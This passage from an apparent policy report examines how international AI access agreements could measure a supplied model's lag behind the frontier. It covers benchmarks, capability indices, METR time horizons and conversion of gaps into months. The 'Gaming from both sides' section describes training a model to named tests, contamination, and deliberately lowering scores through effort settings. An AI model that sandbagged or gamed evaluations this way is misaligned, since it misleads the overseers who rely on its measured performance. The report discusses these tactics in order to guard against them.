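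DeepSeek V4 Pro is close to the frontier on GPQA-Diamond and competition mathematics, but far behind on PortBench, which tests translating command-line programs from one programming language to another. If V4 Pro were the supplied model and GPT-5.5 the frontier, V4 Pro would satisfy a clause that allowed a gap of up to ten points on SWE-Bench Verified, GPQA-Diamond and FrontierScience. If the clause instead named the first three tests in the table, V4 Pro would miss that limit by more than 20 points on each. Averaging doesn't help much, because the mean gap over all nine tests is about 14 points and none of the individual gaps is close to that.

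On the tests DeepSeek chose, its model looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI used its own suite and combined the results with a statistical model, and found that DeepSeek's model performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it could not pick them based on their results. Under a six-month limit, whether the supplier complied would depend on which set of tests was used.

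DeepSeek's gap is 7 points on the public software test and 34 on the private one, PortBench. This could mean that DeepSeek trained its model to do well on public tests, but GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, shows the same pattern, with gaps of 8 and 37 points. PortBench may just be better at separating strong models from weaker ones. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, suspects that leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones do, but calls it naive to explain their results by that alone.

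Saturation also accounts for part of the contrast. On SMT 2025, GPT-5.5 scored 99% and DeepSeek's model 96%. The gap is only three points, but the odds of a correct answer are 99 for GPT-5.5 and 24 for DeepSeek's model, a ratio of 4.1. On ARC-AGI-2, where the gap is 33 points, the ratio is 4.4, so the two gaps are nearly equal by this measure. However, the SMT ratio is sensitive to small changes in score, and would fall to 2.0 if GPT-5.5 had scored 98%.

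The advance commitment is worth copying in an access agreement, but it doesn't make whoever chooses the benchmarks neutral. A state that already knows roughly where its models are strong can choose a favourable list before anyone runs a test. CAISI is also part of the government that would be the supplier in most proposals, and it built PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond itself.

### The useful life of Humanity's Last Exam

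Tests become outdated faster than treaties do. Epoch AI estimates that a test usually takes one to three years to saturate. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam because older tests had saturated.

When Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced Humanity's Last Exam, the best score was below 10%. This was partly because the organisers tried every question on leading models and rejected those that a model could answer (University of Sydney, 2026). If a supplied model was used in such a filter, the test overstates the gap between it and newer models that were not, because the questions it could answer were removed.

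When this exam was new, frontier models scored below 10%. A clause allowing a ten-point gap would have been worthless then, because a model that got every question wrong would have complied.

The exam then changed. Scale Labs describes using models with web search to find questions whose answers were easy to look up, removing them, and replacing some from a reserve. In February 2026, *HLE-Verified* (2026) catalogued faults in the remaining material, including ambiguous questions, wrong answers and flawed solutions. Faults like these lower the highest score a model can legitimately reach. If 5% of the official answers were wrong, a perfect model would score about 95%, and a higher score would suggest the model had seen the answer key.

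By April 2026 Mythos Preview had reached 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them in Anthropic's tests. The score without tools was a rise of more than 45 points in about fifteen months. In October Artificial Analysis replaced the exam in its index with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Opus 5.5 leads that version with 68%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, scores 37%. These scores are in a good range for measuring a gap, but that may not last long, because Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both already score 78% on the half of the questions that test reasoning.

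An agreement signed in early 2025 with this exam in its annex would therefore have needed a new test within two years. A score on HLE-Diamond can't replace one on the original exam, so the laboratory would have to run the same models on both when the agreement switched tests.

### Best performance and reliability

Most benchmarks score a model on one attempt, or on the best of several. A ministry that wants to automate its paperwork also needs to know how often the model fails at easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts that most people can answer, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a photograph. It groups the prompts into families of four close variants.

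The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, over repeated runs and across the variants. The difference was much larger for weaker models. Scores for 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic ranged from 98.5% to 100% when one success was enough, but from 18.6% to 92.4% when the model had to be consistent.

A stricter scoring rule can restore some of the separation between models that a saturated test has lost. If one model succeeds 98% of the time and another 96%, and each attempt is independent, their chances of four successes in a row are 92% and 85%, so the gap grows from two percentage points to seven. This wider gap may also be more relevant to the recipient, since a process that runs unattended depends on every step.

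A lag term based on the exam itself would be narrow, because 73% of the models' wrong answers were in visual perception. The exam also has the filtering problem, because at least one of five models available in mid-2026, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, had to fail each original prompt. A recipient might be using models like these a year later, when the frontier would consist of models that had no part in the selection.

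### Gaming from both sides

Once a test is in the annex, the supplier's companies can, without obvious cheating, train the supplied model on similar tasks. This narrows the measured gap without making the model much better at anything else. Lambert describes a trade in training environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. A developer can build one to mirror a particular benchmark, he notes. Leading American companies pay very high prices for new environments, and followers buy them later at a steep discount. A company could therefore probably raise an older model's score on three named tests cheaply.

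Leaked questions are a separate problem, usually called contamination. Copies of a public test and its answers spread over the internet, and a model trained on them can recall an answer instead of working it out. A model with web search can also look the answer up during the test. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on Humanity's Last Exam, it blocked sources known to discuss the exam. Opus 4.6 then searched the transcripts for copied answers, and confirmed cases were marked wrong.

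Accidental contamination tends to widen the gap. The supplied model is older, so it may have finished training before the questions leaked, while the frontier model finished afterwards. This gives a supplier some grounds to complain that an old public test makes its export model look worse than it is. Deliberate contamination of the supplied model narrows the gap, and no one can tell from the final score which has happened.

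Either side can also deliberately produce a low score, the supplier on the frontier model and the recipient on the supplied one. The 23-point spread between Opus 5.5's lowest and highest effort settings suggests how far a score can be lowered without changing the model's weights. The supplier can lower the score less on a publicly sold model, because its companies advertise their best scores and the laboratory can investigate if its own result is much lower. Unreleased models have no advertised scores, so if the reference frontier includes them, the laboratory needs direct access to them and control over their settings.

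The choice of tests is harder to police, because each side can defend its list as reasonable. The supplier will prefer established tests on which everyone scores well, and the recipient will prefer new ones on which the supplied model does badly. A model's standing can vary widely between tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, scores highest among the models that Artificial Analysis measured on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but is 31 points behind Opus 5.5 on HLE-Diamond. Even a fair list goes out of date, because the topics on which the industry tests its models change every 12 to 18 months, according to Lambert.

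One protection is to agree on a long list of eligible tests and draw a few at random before each round, after the supplier has fixed the version it will deliver. Training to 30 tests takes more work than training to three, and is more likely to improve the model in general. The parties could also add tasks from the recipient's own ministries. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. No model met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two at the top of its benchmark index.

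### Held-out tests

Keeping the questions secret makes contamination and training to the test much harder. Artificial Analysis now bases 60% of its index on tests with private questions or answers. But a recipient state that can't see the questions can't check whether they are fair, correctly marked or relevant to its needs. If the supplier's agency wrote them, the recipient has to take a finding of compliance on trust.

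Hosted access creates a second difficulty, because a laboratory that tests a hosted model has to send every question to the company's servers, where the company may store it. CAISI could test DeepSeek's open-weight model without sending PortBench to DeepSeek, because it could run the model on cloud machines of its own choosing. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic's data-retention rules would have exposed its private questions. In an access agreement, the supplier's companies would normally host both models, so after one use they would know even a test the recipient had written.

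The parties would need less trust if the laboratory filed a hash of the whole question pool with both governments before the first round, used a fresh sample in each round, and published each sample afterwards. Both sides could then check the published questions and confirm that nobody had altered the pool. The supplier's companies would have to delete the test traffic, or run the models on machines that the laboratory controls.

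A public sample also helps. Kelly and colleagues released about a fifth of their prompts, chosen to represent the whole set. Artificial Analysis also released part of its knowledge test, adjusted so that models perform about equally on the public and private parts. If a supplied model later does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, its developers probably trained it on the public ones, and the laboratory can disregard the public part of the score.

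## Setting the lag on a capability index

A capability index gives each model one number, so the parties can write a single limit: "The supplied model shall stand no more than 300 points below the reference frontier on version 2 of the agreed index." The index can add harder tests while the limit stays the same, so the parties don't have to negotiate a new test and a new limit when a benchmark saturates, as they would if the agreement named that benchmark. However, the number comes from a statistical model, which few negotiators can check by hand.

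### Joining tests on one scale

An index compares models that never took the same test by using other models that took both. Suppose model X solves half the tasks in test A, and model Y solves half the tasks in test B. A third model, Z, solves 91% of A and 50% of B. Z's odds of success are about 10 to 1 on A and 1 to 1 on B, so B is harder by a factor of ten in the odds. Since X and Y each have odds of 1 to 1 on their own test, Y must be ahead of X by the same factor. For a real index, a computer does this with dozens of tests and models at once, searching for the model abilities and test difficulties that best fit all the scores.

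The method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students and exam questions. CAISI uses its simplest version, in which each task has only one parameter:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty and p is the chance that the model solves the task. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability, and gives 50% when ability equals difficulty. The odds of success are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out of the ratio of their odds, which depends only on the difference in ability. A gap in ability therefore means the same on easy and hard tasks, unlike a gap in percentage points.

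CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that 400 points on the scale correspond to ten times the odds of solving a task. In CAISI's May evaluation, GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times DeepSeek's odds of solving any given task (10^(460 ÷ 400) ≈ 14).

A delegation that looks for this factor in the test results won't find it. On the nine tests in that evaluation, the ratio of the two models' odds never exceeds about 5, leaving aside one test on which GPT-5.5 had a perfect score. One reason is that tests mix easy and hard tasks. Imagine a test with equal numbers of three kinds of task, on which the stronger model always has 14 times the weaker one's odds:

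| Tasks | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 50% | 93.3% |
| Hard | 1% | 12.4% |
| Whole test | 50% | 68.5% |

The odds ratio for the whole test is only about 2.2, because both models solve nearly all the easy tasks and fail most of the hard ones. The parties should expect a limit in index points to look larger than the differences on individual tests.

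CAISI's May fit gives equal weight to each of five domains (cybersecurity, software, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and, within a domain, to each test. Counting only the nine tests it reported, the single abstract reasoning test has three times the weight of each of the three mathematics tests. DeepSeek's model was 33 percentage points behind on abstract reasoning and at most three behind on the mathematics tests, so different weights would have changed its score. Equal weighting is a judgement about which abilities matter, and the parties to an agreement could reasonably choose other weights.

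### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known public index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which uses scores on whole tests instead of single tasks:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. The slope, α_b, determines how fast scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI illustrates it with two tests of equal difficulty, 145.4 points:

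| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at 140 points | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at 150 points | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The same ECI gap changes the odds of success by different amounts on different benchmarks, because their slopes differ. A gap of eight points multiplies the odds by about 1.9 on WeirdML (e^(0.08 × 8)) and by 5.4 on ARC-AGI.

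The equation fits equally well if someone adds a constant to every capability and difficulty, or stretches the whole scale and adjusts the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The choice of anchors is arbitrary, so a limit in points is meaningless unless the clause names the index. Epoch AI puts GPT-5.5 about eight points above GPT-5. The same gap is roughly 460 points on CAISI's scale, inferred from CAISI's finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro is about level with GPT-5.

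An index can remain useful after any one of its tests saturates, because the tests have models in common. A saturated test still fixes the positions of weaker models, and some of those models have also been run on newer, harder tests, which connects the old part of the scale to the new. This works only if the laboratory runs the same models on both tests while both still give useful scores. Ho and colleagues caution that the difficulty of the newest tests is probably overestimated, since few models do well on them yet. A laboratory that adds a test should therefore run several older models on it as well as the current frontier models.

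Ho and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in the method. It describes each model with a single number, but Claude models did better than predicted on a software test and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The data are also sparse. The paper had only 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the 6,802 possible combinations.

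Non-random gaps in the benchmark data can produce absurd results. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* added groups of people to the data as if they were models. Average people scored above experts in their own fields, because the average people had mostly taken common-sense tests that are easy for humans and hard for AI. An export model could similarly score too high if its supplier enters it only for favourable tests.

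Scores from different sources also reflect different test conditions. On the science test GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI measured 55% for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with a claimed score of 65%. In an agreement, one laboratory should produce all the scores, which also prevents companies from submitting only their best ones.

The strongest models may also lack a score on the index. Epoch AI includes a model only if it has at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, and a frontier model that scores above 90% on most tests may have too few. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview has a score on the separate cybersecurity index but none on the general one. The agreement needs a fallback for such models, such as requiring the supplier to let the laboratory run them on harder tests.

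### Why older scores change

In the example with models X, Y and Z, test B was 400 points harder than test A on CAISI's scale, so Y was 400 points ahead of X. Suppose a fourth model, W, takes both tests and solves 76% of A and 50% of B. Its odds of solving a problem are about a third as high on B as on A, which implies a difference of only 200 points between the tests. If the fit weights Z and W equally, the estimated difference becomes 300 points, and Y's lead over X also shrinks to 300, even though nobody has retested X or Y.

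A contaminated score could have a similar effect. If Z had been trained on the answers to test A and scored 99%, a calculation that left out W would put Y about 800 points ahead of X. Each model has a much smaller effect when the index covers dozens, and Epoch AI describes the usual shifts in its index as slight. A slight shift can still matter if the supplied model is close to the limit.

An index changes more when someone alters its set of tests. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab removed eight of the 38 benchmarks and changed the one that defined zero. GPT-5 scores 2.81 in its version and 2.65 in the original paper, but the two scales have different zero points. CAISI also changed its index between May and July 2026. The first version used 16 benchmarks in five domains. The second used 15, and the tests CAISI describes for it cover only four domains, omitting abstract reasoning.

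The anchors also need exact names, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet has two versions, from June and October 2024. Ho and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 at high effort is 0.84 units above the June version and 0.68 above the October one. If 20 index points represent the smaller distance instead of the larger, every gap on the index grows by about 24%.

The number of models in the fit also matters. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) simulated 18,000 combinations of conditions and found that the faster calculation methods can rank models unreliably when the models are few or similar in ability. An agreement that covers only a handful of models should therefore have the laboratory test a few dozen others too; CAISI used 35 models.

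"Version 2" in the clause therefore has to mean a fixed list of tests, models, weights and anchors, plus the code that calculates the result.

### METR's time horizon

Index points mean little to a minister, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, offers a scale in hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

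METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each model six times on every task, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5 this was about 2 hours 17 minutes. The figure measures how hard the tasks are, and the model usually finishes them much faster than a person.

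Horizons grow exponentially, so a lag term should set a ratio: "The supplied model's 50% time horizon shall be at least a quarter of the reference frontier's." Kwa and colleagues estimate a horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, a frontier model in 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research and development are also getting harder to measure.

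Capability is especially hard to measure on long tasks. METR warned in May 2026 that its task suite at the time gave unreliable results above 16 hours and that results below that level could also be very uncertain. In March, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gave the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite had few very long tasks and that the human times for them were more often guesses. If Opus 4.6 had been the reference frontier, the supplier's duty under the sample clause could have been anywhere from 1.3 to 16.5 hours.

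New tasks help only for a while. If horizons double every 131 days, as METR (2026) estimated for the period since 2023, they grow almost sevenfold in a year. A laboratory that can barely measure a 16-hour horizon today would need, a year later, tasks that take an expert about 110 hours, or nearly three working weeks. It would also have to pay several experts to attempt each one.

When capability is measured in hours, equal multiples of time are not equal steps in difficulty. A ratio of one quarter can therefore stand for a small or a large difference in ability, depending on where the two models are on the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was thus much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours,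 though both are tenfold increases.

The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error cancels out of the ratio if it affects both models equally, which is another reason to prefer a ratio to a minimum number of hours.

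Time horizons also depend on the version of the task suite. The estimated doubling time of 131 days comes from version 1.1, while METR's estimate on version 1.0 was 165 days. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven models on both versions and found larger differences between them on version 1.1. By its central estimate, a model with four times another's horizon on version 1.0 has about 5.3 times the other's horizon on version 1.1, so a supplier could comply under one version and fail under the other.

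The scale is easier to game when it has few tasks in a given range. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original data had only 14 tasks lasting between one and four hours, all on publicly known topics. A company could raise an export model's horizon by training it on those topics. METR's tasks also come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons for other valuable work to differ by orders of magnitude. A ministry that wants help with tax appeals therefore learns little from these tasks.

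Finally, METR has limited capacity and doesn't promise to test every model. Its page listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the recent models without a figure. If a clause relies on METR's published results, the parties could have no figure for either the supplied model or the frontier unless they commission the tests themselves.

### Safeguards

Capability tests often measure a model that ordinary users can't get. For its July assessment, CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards switched off, to measure the most the models could do. These safeguards include separate filters that screen requests and answers. CAISI left on the safeguards that developers train into the models. The public versions have both kinds, so on sensitive subjects the scores overstate what a customer gets.

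Suppose a supplied model solves 80% of a set of equally hard cybersecurity tasks, and the export filters then block every fifth task. Its success rate falls to 64%, and its odds of success fall from 4 to about 1.8. On CAISI's scale, that is a loss of about 140 points on those tasks, nearly a third of the gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. If the laboratory tests the model without the filters, the measured lag will not include this loss.

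For a maximum lag, the laboratory should test the supplied model as the recipient receives it, and the frontier model as the supplier's domestic customers receive it. A minimum lag protects the supplier's lead, and users sometimes find ways around filters, so the supplier can fairly ask the laboratory to test both models with system-level safeguards off. The agreement may therefore need two scores for each model. Only the supplier's companies can switch off safeguards on a hosted model, so the laboratory needs a right to access the models without them.

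### Effort and test procedure

Elicitation means getting a model to show its best performance, through prompts, tools and computing effort. Small choices can have large effects on the results. For its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from the developer, Z.ai, and scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt. The Decoder describes a study in which GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours on cybersecurity tasks with a budget of two million tokens, and 10.5 hours with ten million. A supplier could formally comply by having its export model tested with the larger budget and then selling the recipient only the smaller one.

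The annex should therefore tie the test budget to the service that the recipient can buy. The budget can be counted with CAISI's formula, in which each output token counts in full, each unique input token counts as 23% of a token, and every input token, including repeats, adds another 2%. An agent that writes 500,000 tokens and reads one million unique tokens, or ten million counting repeats, uses 500,000 + 230,000 + 200,000 = 930,000 weighted tokens, just under the limit of one million that CAISI set for two of its tests.

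The laboratory also has to test the copy of the model that answers the recipient's requests. Companies can save computing power by running a model with less precise weights. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in this compressed form because Z.ai appeared to serve it that way to users, and checked that the compression did not noticeably reduce performance. An access agreement could require the same check on the export service.

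### Who bears the uncertainty

Index scores are estimates, so the clause has to specify what happens when the limit falls within the margin of error. CAISI's 95% intervals for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are both ±28 points. If the errors are independent, the margin for the gap is √(28² + 28²), or about 40 points. The interval for the 460-point gap is then 420 to 500 points, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 11 to 18.

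Under a maximum lag of 450 points, this result proves neither compliance nor breach. If the supplier has to prove compliance, it needs a measured gap of 410 or less. If the recipient has to prove a breach, the measured gap can be as high as 490. The burden should normally fall on the supplier, because it controls the laboratory's access and would otherwise gain from imprecise results. The clause also has to state the confidence level. Epoch AI publishes 90% intervals, which are about a sixth narrower than 95% intervals for the same data.

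### Cyber ability and the overall score

A single overall number can hide a large weakness in one field. In its July assessment, CAISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. In cybersecurity, it matched the newer Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* suggests the opposite pattern, with open-weight models 6–7 months behind in cybersecurity in October but only four months behind in general ability in May, although these figures cover different models and periods.

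Even within cybersecurity, a model can be further behind on some tasks than on others. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 performed like Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks but like the older Opus 4.5 on longer exercises. A state that wants a model for cyber defence can't tell from an overall score whether the model is good at that work.

A supplier can exploit an index that averages across domains by supplying a specialised model. Suppose the index is roughly the average of five domain scores, and the supplied model is 800 points behind the frontier model in cybersecurity and 50 behind in each of the other four domains. The overall gap is (800 + 4 × 50) ÷ 5 = 200 points, which complies with a limit of 200. But in cybersecurity, the frontier model's odds of solving a given task are 100 times those of the supplied model.

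The choice of domains can change the result as much as the model does. The same model is 300 points behind if the recipient persuades the laboratory to split cybersecurity into attack and defence, but 175 behind if the supplier persuades it to split mathematics into algebra and geometry. Epoch AI's method has a similar problem because it counts each benchmark separately. Ho and colleagues point out that dividing one benchmark into two similar halves in effect doubles its weight. The parties should therefore agree on the domains and their weights before they see any results.

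Results on individual tasks can help expose a model trained for the index. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* explains that failing easy tasks while passing much harder ones is suspicious, even if the model's total score looks ordinary. The pattern may also have an innocent cause, such as a filter that blocks certain easy questions, so it justifies an investigation but doesn't prove a breach.

The recipient can best protect itself against a lopsided model by setting a second limit for each domain it cares about, for example 200 points overall and 400 in any one field. The supplier also needs domain limits if it wants to withhold offensive cyber ability while sharing everything else. Each domain score is based on fewer tests and has a wider margin of error, so the laboratory may have to add tests. Epoch AI added 34 cybersecurity benchmarks to build its cyber index because the general index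 contained almost none.

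## Converting an index gap into months

When a supplied model is eight index points behind the frontier, the gap in months is usually given as the time-equivalent lag, which is how long ago the frontier was at the supplied model's level. To calculate it, the laboratory needs a dated history of frontier scores and a rule for placing the supplied model in that history. The rule matters because the frontier score rises only when a better model is released, and the supplied model's score usually falls between two past frontier scores.

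### Four ways to convert

The lag in months can depend heavily on the conversion rule, as it does for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on April 20, 2026. In Epoch AI's data from May, it scores 151.6, which is between GPT-5 (released August 7, 2025) at 150.0 and Gemini 3 Pro (released November 18, 2025) at 153.5.

The parties can count from the first frontier model that scored at or above the supplied model, which here is Gemini 3 Pro and gives a lag of 5.0 months. A supplier will like this rule because it gives the shortest lag, and can fairly argue that the public frontier was below Kimi K2.6's level until November 18. The recipient can reply that Kimi K2.6 still hasn't matched Gemini 3 Pro. If the parties instead count from GPT-5, the last frontier model in this comparison that Kimi K2.6 beats, the lag is 8.4 months.

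Interpolation gives a date between the releases of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Kimi K2.6 scores 1.6 points above GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Pro scores 3.45 points above GPT-5, so Kimi K2.6 is 46% of the way from GPT-5 to Gemini 3 Pro. The two releases were 103 days apart, and 46% of that is 48 days. Adding 48 days to GPT-5's release date of August 7 gives September 24, 2025, and a lag of 6.8 months. This rule isn't designed to favour either side, but its result depends on which models are in the history. GPT-5 Pro came out on October 7, 2025, and scores only 0.3 points above GPT-5 in Epoch AI's later data. Including it shortens the interpolated lag to about 6.0 months, and the lag counted from the model just below Kimi K2.6 to 6.4 months.

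A fitted trend line uses the whole history instead of just the two neighbouring data points. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the models that set a new record from September 2024 to June 2026, and found that the frontier rose by 14 points a year. In the September 2026 data behind that line, Kimi K2.6 scores 151.0. The line reaches that score around August 31, 2025, which makes the lag 7.6 months. The actual frontier reached it later, with Gemini 3 Pro, so the line gives a longer lag, which helps the recipient. The line helps the supplier when the frontier reached the supplied model's score ahead of the trend.

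The fourth method is to forecast when the weaker side will reach today's frontier. On April 20 the best model in Epoch AI's May data was GPT-5.4 Pro, at 157.7, 6.1 points above Kimi K2.6. If open-weight models also gained 14 points a year, they would need 5.3 months to close that gap, reaching GPT-5.4 Pro's score in late September, 6.8 months after its release.

| Method | Lag of Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026 |
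|---|---|
| First frontier model at or above (Gemini 3 Pro) | 5.0 months |
| Interpolation between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8 months |
| Trend line, September data | 7.6 months |
| Last frontier model below (GPT-5) | 8.4 months |
| Forecast, counted from April 20 | 5.3 months |
| Forecast, counted from GPT-5.4 Pro's release | 6.8 months |

The forecast is the least reliable of these. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, appeared on July 16 and scored 6.3 points more than Kimi K2.6 in the September data, whereas a rate of 14 points a year would have predicted a gain of only 3.3. A forecast also makes little sense for a recipient that has given up its own programme, because the recipient's level rises when the supplier delivers an upgrade, and the supplier would be forecasting its own actions.

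Unlike the other methods, the forecast reflects a jump at the frontier. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 159.4. The gap grew from 6.1 points to almost 8, but the time-equivalent lag grew by only three days. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) found a similar contrast for Kimi K3. K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind when counted from the two neighbouring frontier models, while a forecast gave 11 months between the preview of Anthropic's Mythos model and the first Chinese model to match it. A recipient that fears being left behind by a sudden jump should therefore ask for a limit in points as well as in months.

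Negotiators may take the shortcut of dividing the gap in points by the frontier's yearly rise. At 14 points a year, an eight-point gap is 6.9 months. A faster rise makes the same gap shorter in months, so a supplier gains by arguing that the frontier is moving fast. scaling01 calculated that Anthropic's models alone gained about 25 points a year if an estimated score for Mythos Preview is included, and 18 if it isn't. Eight points would then be 3.8 or 5.3 months. At the 6 points a year that Epoch AI found for models without step-by-step reasoning, they would be 16 months. A clause that relies on a trend line therefore has to name the models and the period used to calculate it.

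### How eight points came to four months

Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of eight points, or four months, since January. It noted that eight points is also about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Those two models came out eight and a half months apart, so a reader could easily conclude that one of the figures is wrong.

This is partly because the two models show how large the gap is, but not how fast the frontier advances. GPT-5 was almost exactly on Epoch AI's later trend line, while GPT-5.5 was 1.5 points below it. GPT-5.5 wasn't the best model on its release date, because GPT-5.5 Pro came out the same day. The trend line rises eight points in 6.9 months.

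Most of the rest comes from how Epoch AI decides that one model has caught up with another. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model and looks for the most recent date on which the frontier was not significantly better. It tests this by bootstrapping, or recalculating the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores. An open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the older frontier model in at least 5% of the recalculations. Epoch AI says the average lag would be six months instead of four if it required the open-weight model to have a strictly higher score.

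The 5% rule can greatly change the lag in a single case, as two invented error figures show. If the standard error of the difference between Kimi K2.6 and each frontier model is two points, Kimi K2.6 can trail a model by about 3.3 points (1.645 × 2) and still count as level with it. It is then level with any model scoring up to 154.9. The first frontier model above that score was GPT-5.3 Codex, on February 5, 2026, so the lag is 2.4 months. If the standard error is four points, the allowed deficit is 6.6 points. Kimi K2.6 then counts as level with GPT-5.4 Pro, the best model on April 20, so there is no lag.

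Under this rule, worse data shorten the lag. That may suit a researcher who wants to avoid overstating a gap, but in an agreement it would reward a supplier for allowing only a few tests. The parties could reverse the rule, so that the supplied model counts as equal to an older frontier model only if it beats that model in at least 95% of the recalculations. The clause needs to state this percentage because, with a standard error of two points, Kimi K2.6 would be 2.4 months behind at 5%, 5.0 months at 50% and 8.4 months at 95%.

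### Published estimates

Several organisations have estimated how far open-weight or Chinese models are behind the best American ones. These estimates are of limited use for choosing a lag, because the followers are independent developers who can close the gap for reasons specific to them, including distillation (training on a stronger model's answers). But the estimates are good evidence of how well a lag can be measured.

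Estimates of the lag for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on June 16, 2026, vary unusually widely. Z.ai placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, which were then two months and less than three weeks old, respectively. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives a lag of 3.4 months, counted from the release of GPT-5.4, the first closed model to match or exceed GLM-5.2's score on the Artificial Analysis index. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 most similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months old. In Epoch AI's September data, the first frontier model to score above GLM-5.2 is Gemini 3 Pro, which gives a lag of 6.9 months.

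yaroslavvb's rule and the one that gives 6.9 months are the same, so the difference between those two figures comes from the index. The contrast is larger for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The rule gives 2.2 months on the Artificial Analysis index, where the model to match is Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 8.5 months on Epoch AI's, where it is GPT-5. CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months, comes from trend lines on a third index. scaling01 thinks the Artificial Analysis index measures everyday usefulness better than general capability, because agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of it in July. A recipient that mainly wants help with office work could reasonably prefer such an index, but it should know that the supplier may find the limit much easier to meet.

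The measured lag also depends on whether the tests are public. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks put open-weight models 4–6 months behind closed models on public tests and 8–10 months behind on private ones. For each score threshold, usually set every five percentage points, it measured the time between the first closed model to pass and the first open-weight model to pass. Training aimed at public tests could explain the difference. But the private figure may be somewhat too high, because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions secret, and faulty hosting can lower the scores.

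In cybersecurity, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag of leading open-weight models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Both ends of the newer range come from GLM-5.2, which lags by four months on narrow tasks and just under seven on long simulated attacks. AISI treats the second figure as weaker evidence because it has fewer of these simulations.

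| Date of estimate | Source | Models and measure | Method | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight, general index | Average since January 2023 | 3 |
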